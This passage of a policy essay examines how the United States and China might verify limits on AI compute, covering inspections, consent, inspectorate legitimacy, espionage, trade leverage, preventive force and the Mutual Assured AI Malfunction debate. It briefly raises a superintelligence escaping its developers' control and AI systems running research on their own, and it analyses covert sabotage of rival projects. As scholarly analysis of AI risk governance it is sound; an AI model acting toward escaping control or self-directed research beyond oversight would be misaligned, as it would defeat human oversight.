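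A state that has agreed to inspections can still leave the treaty, but while it stays in, it can't decide visit by visit whether to admit inspectors. If it turns them away from a site the treaty covers, the other side can rightly accuse it of breaking its promise.

Getting states to agree to verification is a political problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) says major powers may find intrusive verification unacceptable, particularly at sensitive sites, though it cites the START treaties as some precedent. A refusal would deny the verifier access, but it wouldn't show that verification by agreement is wrong.

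### Consent under pressure

Consent counts for less when the party giving it has no real choice. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) gives the example of a weak democracy that joins the World Trade Organization because it would suffer badly outside, and calls such participation "hardly voluntary".

Iraq's acceptance of inspectors after 1991 was even less voluntary. But Iraq was on parole for its earlier aggression, as Walzer put it in The New Republic, and neither China nor the United States has lost a war that would put it in that position.

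Both can also refuse a treaty and go on building AI. Fear of a race might push them to sign, but that alone wouldn't invalidate their consent. A patient who agrees to an operation for fear of dying still consents. The case would be different if the surgeon had caused the illness, and a Chinese official might say that American export controls put the United States in that surgeon's position. If the United States offered to relax the controls in return for inspections, China would be bargaining under a chip shortage that the United States had partly created. China could still turn the offer down, because it would have Huawei's chips and those it already owns. The offer therefore looks more like hard bargaining than coercion, although this argument would be weaker the less China could make for itself.

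The worry is more serious for other countries. Malaysia hosts data centres full of American chips and makes no comparable chips of its own. If Washington and Beijing wrote the rules together and told Malaysia to admit inspectors or lose its chip supply, its signature would be weak evidence that it thought the rules fair. Giving such countries a say in drafting the rules and a share of the benefits would make their consent more meaningful.

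### Governments that do not speak for their people

Buchanan and Keohane also argue that a government that systematically violates its citizens' human rights cannot make an international institution legitimate by agreeing to it, because such a government has "no legitimacy to transfer". Many Americans would apply this to China's government, which voters cannot remove.

An opponent of inspections can't easily combine this point with Walzer's. The presumption of fit implies that the Chinese government can sign for China. An opponent who rejects that signature because the government is unrepresentative is judging a foreign political community, and so gives up the first step of the objection.

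A critic who never accepted Walzer doesn't face that difficulty. For that critic, whether verification is justified depends on what the agreement does to the people it binds. Beijing's signature couldn't justify a treaty that helped it imprison dissidents. But Chinese citizens lose much less when an inspector counts chips in Hohhot. If the treaty makes a catastrophe less likely, they also benefit along with everyone else.

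Inspections could violate users' privacy, though. Data centres hold people's medical questions and private messages, and an agreement between two governments doesn't mean those users have consented to a foreign official reading them. Inspectors therefore have a moral reason, in addition to the host's security concerns, to prefer hashes and sealed re-running to reading the records.

Chinese negotiators would also have doubts about who speaks for the United States. An American president can make some agreements without the Senate, and a successor can abandon them, as Trump did when he left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The Asia Society notes that the AI channel opened in Geneva in 2024 didn't survive the change of administration. Beijing has to guess how long an American promise will last, which doesn't require deciding whether American democracy is a good system.

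### A permanent inspectorate

Consent is weaker when a treaty sets up a permanent body. The states agree once, and for years afterwards unelected officials decide which sites to visit and how to interpret unclear rules. In his 1980 essay, Walzer was wary of giving "some set of global bureaucrats" the authority to decide when human rights justified a war. An AI inspectorate would have far less power than that, but a single report from it could end a treaty.

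Powerful members may also influence the inspectorate. In an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, former IAEA official Tariq Rauf says that members fund and govern such bodies, and that some have more influence than others and are prepared to use it. Most of what remains of the objection rests on this influence. A Chinese engineer could accept that Beijing had agreed to inspections and still doubt that the inspectorate would treat an odd meter reading in Hohhot the same way as one in Texas.

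Buchanan and Keohane offer a way to test the legitimacy of an institution like this when no world government supervises it. By legitimacy they mean the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. They look for the continuing consent of democratic states, and ask whether the institution avoids serious injustice, provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and follows its own procedures. Outsiders often can't check this directly because insiders know more. Buchanan and Keohane therefore suggest watching whether the institution gives reasons for its decisions and releases the information critics need to check those reasons. If it persistently refuses, outsiders should presume it illegitimate, much as a buyer should suspect a used car that the seller won't let a mechanic examine.

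The test is harder to apply to AI because an inspectorate would hold laboratories' secrets and would have to withhold a great deal even if it were honest. It could still publish how many visits it made in each country, what kind of evidence led to each one and how often it asked for more access. Officials from both sides with security clearances could read the rest.

Governments could also try something closer to the mechanic's examination. If the treaty allowed it, each could hide a few test clusters on its own territory and record their locations in sealed envelopes. If the inspectors found none of ten clusters, outsiders could be 95 per cent confident that the inspectors' chance of finding such a cluster was below 26 per cent. Comparing the two countries' results would give some evidence about bias, though ten clusters on each side would reveal only a large difference.

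Buchanan and Keohane emphasize the role of independent groups that each collect different information about an institution. Its officials have a reason to behave well because they can't tell what these groups collectively know or when someone will combine it. If an AI inspectorate certified that Horinger drew 87 megawatts when Epoch AI's images implied 170, someone would question the discrepancy. But such groups can work much more freely in the United States than in China, so a Chinese official might reasonably complain that they would catch the inspectorate's mistakes about the United States more often than its mistakes about China.

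The requirement of democratic consent fits even less well, since it gives Beijing's agreement no special weight, and the inspectorate couldn't enter China without that agreement. The demand for public reasons might fit better. Kondratenkov said in his speech that the IAEA should rely only on information it is ready to defend in open debate, which is close to what Buchanan and Keohane want. Russia may have a less principled motive, since the rule would exclude much of the evidence from intelligence agencies, which can seldom defend their sources in public. An inspectorate could partly meet the demand by using a secret tip to choose a site but basing its finding only on what inspectors saw there.

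### Joint teams and local experts

Argentina and Brazil have run a joint nuclear agency since 1991, and each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The IAEA carries out joint inspections with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority. Cooley and Moran say that such inspections save resources, and that the procedures have to keep the IAEA's conclusions independent.

A joint American and Chinese team could work in a similar way. Both sides would count the same chips, watch the same re-run and sign one statement of what they found. If they disagreed about what it meant, each would write its own opinion, so the governments could tell the agreed facts from the interpretations. The joint signature would make it harder for either government to dismiss an unwelcome count as foreign propaganda. Requiring both sides to agree on the interpretation as well would give the host a veto.

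The teams would need people with both technical skill and some authority, and the Asia Society thinks both governments have trouble combining the two. CAISI knows how to test models but can't control their release, and Beijing has no clearly empowered body for judging the risks of frontier AI. Researchers can start before officials are ready, and Shih and colleagues want both countries to develop verification methods through research that each can trust. People from both countries who had built a meter and attacked it together would at least know what its readings could show.

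Local experts can explain what a visitor would misread, but those who live in the host country may be afraid of its government, and those who have left may have outdated knowledge or a grievance. Inspectors can still use their advice if they check it. For example, if a Chinese lawyer blames the team's two-day wait at the gate on the ministry's three signatures, the inspectors can ask for the dates on the last ten permits. If all ten went through in an afternoon, the explanation was wrong. If they took two days each, the delay was probably routine.

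## Verification without the other state's consent

If China refused every proposal for inspections, Washington would still want to know what the chips in Hohhot were doing. Beijing would want to know the same about Abilene if the United States refused. Both governments have ways of finding out that need no permission, and either could try to force the other to open its doors. The options below run from the least intrusive to the most:

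| Option | Main legal limit | If the conclusion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Watching from orbit | Hardly any | Take more pictures |
| Buying commercial data | The seller's country may forbid the sale | Compare with other data |
| Recruiting sources | A crime in the host state; unsettled in international law | Ask someone else, though an exposed source may be in prison |
| Entering computer networks | Unsettled, and governments openly disagree | Hard to repair if the host took it for an attack |
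| Making trade depend on inspection | Usually lawful, unless a treaty promises the trade | Resume the trade |
| Demanding inspection under threat of force | Unlawful unless the force itself would be lawful | Withdraw the threat, if fighting hasn't started |
| Attacking a suspected project | Unlawful except in self-defence or with Security Council authority | Mostly beyond repair |

### The law of non-intervention

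Article 2 of the United Nations Charter forbids members from threatening or using force against any state's territory or political independence. It also bars the UN itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through Security Council enforcement action. The rule that one state may not interfere in another's affairs by other means comes mainly from customary international law. The General Assembly set out that rule in the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, which also forbids using economic or political measures to coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights.

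The leading case is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, which Nicaragua won against the United States over American support for the contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan ports. Under the Court's test, an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion to influence a choice the other state is entitled to make freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Arming rebels meets that test, but photographing a data centre doesn't, because it doesn't coerce anyone.

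The judgment also helps answer whether states are free to make their own choices about AI development. The United States had complained that Nicaragua's military buildup was excessive. The Court answered that international law has no rules limiting a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. By the same reasoning, a government that has accepted no such limits on AI is probably free to train as large a model as it likes, subject to any duty to prevent serious harm abroad. It can give up some of that freedom by agreeing to a compute cap, since the Court saw no obstacle to states binding themselves by agreement, even on domestic policy.

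Negotiators would need to specify who owes the promise to whom. In 1979 Nicaragua's new leaders told the Organization of American States that they planned free elections, and the US Congress later accused them of breaking their word. The International Court of Justice found that they had made only a political pledge. The court added that even if the promise to the organisation had been binding, the United States could not have insisted on it, because only the organisation could monitor compliance. If Xi announced a compute cap in a speech to the UN, Washington might likewise have no legal right to enforce it. A treaty in which the United States and China promise the cap to each other would avoid this problem.

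### Satellites and the 1972 treaties

Satellites can observe a country without its permission, because no state owns the space above its territory. Aircraft do need permission to enter another country's airspace, which is why the Soviet Union could object to the American U-2 spy plane it shot down in 1960. But a state can still try to blind a satellite or hide what it is meant to observe.

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. In both, each side promised to use its national technical means of verification in line with international law and not to interfere with the other's. They also promised not to use deliberate concealment to impede verification, although neither had to change its current construction practices.

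An AI treaty could borrow this clause almost word for word. Amazon could keep building data centres with no obvious fans outside, because that is already its standard design. A state that began moving its cooling plant underground the month after signing would have to justify the change. The exemption for current practices would cause more disputes than it did with missiles, because companies redesign data centres every year or two, usually for commercial reasons.

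The 1972 texts did not list the means they protected. Both sides understood those means to include satellites, but nobody took the texts as permission to recruit the other side's officials. The protection has since lapsed. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, which repeated the 1972 promises, has expired. The United States and China have no such agreement.

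### Buying data and spying

Governments can buy satellite images, shipping records and company filings on the open market. International law barely restricts these purchases, but the state being monitored can punish the seller. In 2023 China widened its anti-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security. A Chinese consultant who sells figures on power contracts may therefore face a risk that the American buyer doesn't. The United States restricts sales of bulk personal data to China, but this does little to hide a data centre whose permits are published on a county website.

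Nearly every state employs spies and punishes foreign ones. No general treaty bans espionage in peacetime. Some lawyers conclude that international law permits it, others that it violates the sovereignty of the state where it takes place, and still others that international law does not regulate it. Governments that catch spies usually prosecute or expel them and seldom take the matter to an international court, so there are few rulings to settle the question.

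Copying a laboratory's training records probably isn't a prohibited intervention, because it doesn't coerce the host state. Doing so through a computer network may still violate the host's sovereignty. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations. The French defence ministry took nearly the opposite view a year later, treating attacks on French systems as breaches of French sovereignty.

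An intrusion is also easy to misread. An engineer who finds an intruder in the training cluster can't tell whether they came to read the logs, steal the model or wreck the run. Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spying to measure a rival's progress is close to stealing the secrets needed to overtake it. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage. An agency that took a company's training code to count operations would struggle to prove that it hadn't shared the code with its own country's laboratories.

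Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would openly accommodate information gathering by states, including independent American and Chinese efforts to check compliance. This would give intelligence a recognised place in the system, but China would presumably still imprison an American agent caught spying on its territory.

### Trade in exchange for inspection

A government that rejects inspectors on principle may accept them in return for chips. The on-site audits proposed in the Chip Security Act are a small step toward this, since they would make access to American chips depend on letting someone check where the chips are.

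The Nicaragua judgment is permissive about economic pressure. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a general trade embargo. The Court did not regard any of this as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. It held that a state need not continue trade longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it to. The embargo did, however, violate a 1956 commercial treaty between the two countries. The closest equivalent to that treaty for the United States and China is their membership of the World Trade Organization, whose rules contain exceptions for security.

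Offering chips in exchange for inspections is therefore probably lawful, despite the broad wording of the 1970 Declaration. China refines most of the world's rare earths and restricted their export during the 2025 trade dispute. It could similarly offer export licences in exchange for access to American data centres.

Inspections obtained this way are limited by the seller's leverage. American auditors might be able to inspect Nvidia chips in a Shenzhen data centre, but China would not have to show them any of its own Ascend chips. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if either country refuses inspections altogether, the other could slow the refusing country's AI development with export controls or by disrupting its projects. Export controls might well slow a rival down, but they don't reveal what it is doing, and they give it a reason to make more of its own chips, which are harder to count.

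### Demanding inspection under threat

The UN Charter bans threats of force as well as attacks, so if bombing a data centre would be unlawful, threatening to bomb it unless inspectors are let in is also unlawful. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that a state signs because of such a threat is void. Inspectors admitted this way would have no legal right to be there, and the host could expel them as soon as the threat looked less credible.

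The Security Council can lawfully make such demands. It can investigate any situation that might endanger peace, and it can order sanctions and authorise force, as it did with Iraq. But the United States and China have vetoes, so the Council can't compel either of them, though it could act against a third country that worried them both. The coalition in the MIRI draft would do something similar. It would start with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a dangerous project if needed.

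### Preventive force with safeguards

States may use force in self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments extend this to an imminent attack. A training run is not an armed attack, and any harm from it might be months or years away. In 1981 Israel destroyed a reactor near Baghdad to stop Iraq from one day building a bomb, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. In *Preventive war a useful tool*, Steinberg (2005) called the Bush administration's later doctrine of preventive force a major departure from the agreed rules. He still wanted governments to keep preventive force as a more limited option, for instance against the spread of weapons.

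Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, tried to work out what would make that option acceptable. They define preventive force as military action against harm that is neither occurring nor imminent. They start from the premise that force is sometimes permissible to stop massive human rights violations already under way, and argue that it may sometimes be permissible to prevent them, but only within institutions that hold governments to account:

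1. A state that wants to act makes a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to a later review.
3. After the action, an impartial body judges whether the state's claims were accurate and the force proportionate.
4. The attacker faces penalties if the findings go against it. States that opposed the action face penalties if the findings go against them.
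5. If the Security Council blocks the action, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own accountability rules.

A powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit assets beforehand, an arrangement used to end the US-Iran hostage crisis in 1981. The Council could also agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that the attacker could not veto the findings. Under the current Charter, a state that claims self-defence reports on its own conduct.

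The deposit would make exaggeration expensive. Suppose a government must deposit $100 billion and will lose it if the reviewers find no forbidden project. After one alarm from the checks described earlier, there is about a 49 per cent chance that the project is real, so the government's expected loss is $51 billion. A second independent alarm raises the chance to 94 per cent and cuts the expected loss to $6 billion. The government would therefore have a strong reason to check again before attacking.

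In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), Steven Lee disputed the argument for preventive force. One moral difficulty is that a preventive strike kills people who have not attacked anyone and might never have done so. Criminal law does punish conspirators before they act, but only after a court has heard their side.

The penalty for states that wrongly oppose an attack could also silence honest doubters. At 49 per cent, a government that advised patience would be wrong about half the time through no fault of its own, so the reviewers would have to judge whether its advice was reasonable as well as whether it was right. China would never let a coalition of democracies decide whether someone may bomb it, and no contract among the attacker's allies would stop a nuclear-armed target from retaliating. The proposal would therefore work much better against a weak state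 with a dangerous project than against either superpower.

In a later paper, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane turned to arrangements in which a state authorises intervention on its own territory in advance. A compute treaty could include a mild version. The parties might agree that if inspectors confirm an undeclared cluster, a joint team may switch it off. Enforcement would then rest on consent again, though the team would still have to gain access to the site.

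### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten each other's AI projects whatever the law says. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a state close to having the only superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it might keep control of the system and dominate them, or lose control and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it is finished. If every state knows this, none should expect to gain from a bid for dominance. They call this scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

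The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate. Such an attack would be obvious, whereas under MAIM a state acts first, on its own judgement of what a rival is building. The main trigger Hendrycks and colleagues give as an example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. To make acting first less dangerous, they want states to make clear how their responses would escalate, from covert interference to open attack, and to build data centres away from cities. They also want inspections, and think the threat of disruption would give states the leverage to demand them.

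Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely this is to happen, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state making threats, though the roles could be reversed. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China will disrupt American development enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington will back down to avoid a world war. The result is

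0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 per cent.

These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how much has to go as planned. If the first two steps happen and Washington doesn't back down, two nuclear powers could go to war.

Many critics doubt that anyone could detect the trigger. Arnold imagines American analysts who notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. They could also miss a new model design that needs few extra chips. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, although they had been watching China closely.

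Recursive self-improvement would be even harder to detect from outside. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps without ever doing anything that clearly justified a response. METR couldn't settle a similar question after eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the company's help, and a foreign intelligence service would have only fragmentary evidence.

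MIRI also finds the demand for inspections circular. To get inspectors in, a state would threaten to act if its rival crossed a line, but it needs those inspectors to see whether the rival has crossed it. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be ordinary blackmail and much more likely to start a war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact red line. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. If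 states do misunderstand each other, a mild early response would show the other side that it had gone too far.

The first of these replies is fair, but the comparison with infrastructure is weaker. Everyone would know if the American power grid had gone down, whereas a state under MAIM could be attacked for something it hadn't done. Mild responses also work as warnings only if the target knows who was responsible and why. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists difficult attribution among MAIM's problems. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. They may be right, but an engineer who thinks the cluster has merely broken down won't learn what Beijing will tolerate.

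They write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", which would make disabling the project self-defence. Current law doesn't support this, because nobody has carried out or launched an armed attack. They expect norms to change as governments recognise the danger. They may, but a state that acted before then would be relying on a rule its target had never accepted.

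*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence, but warns that it could become dangerously unstable if only missiles could still stop a project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace the threats with formal American and Chinese commitments not to pre-empt each other's progress, backed by better intelligence and by societies that can withstand AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. Resilience reduces the need for accurate knowledge of the rival, because a state that can absorb a surprise has less reason to strike on suspicion. It offers little protection if the surprise is as large as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. MIRI would keep deterrence but apply it much earlier, when a state makes advanced chips or concentrates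 them in data centres. Outsiders could watch for that far more easily, though the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

### Mistakes that another visit can't correct

Suppose two states are both keeping their word, and each has a 5 per cent chance a year of a false alarm about the other. If they respond to alarms by asking for a visit, they will have about one pointless visit every ten years. If they respond by attacking, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within five years is

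1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

Waiting for a second, independent alarm would cut this to about 2.5 per cent. It would also take time and, if each check detects 90 per cent of violations, lower the chance of catching one to 81 per cent. Without inspectors, a state may struggle to find a second method that good.

Supporters of deterrence can fairly answer that the harm from missing a real bid for dominance might be just as permanent. Buchanan and Keohane recognise the trade-off. Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by 1939 it was far harder to stop. A government that fears being too late has a good argument for seeking inspections early, while it can still recover from being wrong. The argument for attacking early is much weaker, because the evidence is weakest then.

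An attack can also leave the attacker knowing less. An inspector who misreads a meter in Hohhot can return with an engineer the next week, but a strike may destroy the meter and lead the state to end access to other sites. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks. For months afterwards, the agency could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

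Walzer's presumption of fit concerns foreigners who don't understand another country's politics. An attacker who does understand them can still pick the wrong building. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Washington apologised and paid compensation, but many people in China still believe the Americans did it on purpose.
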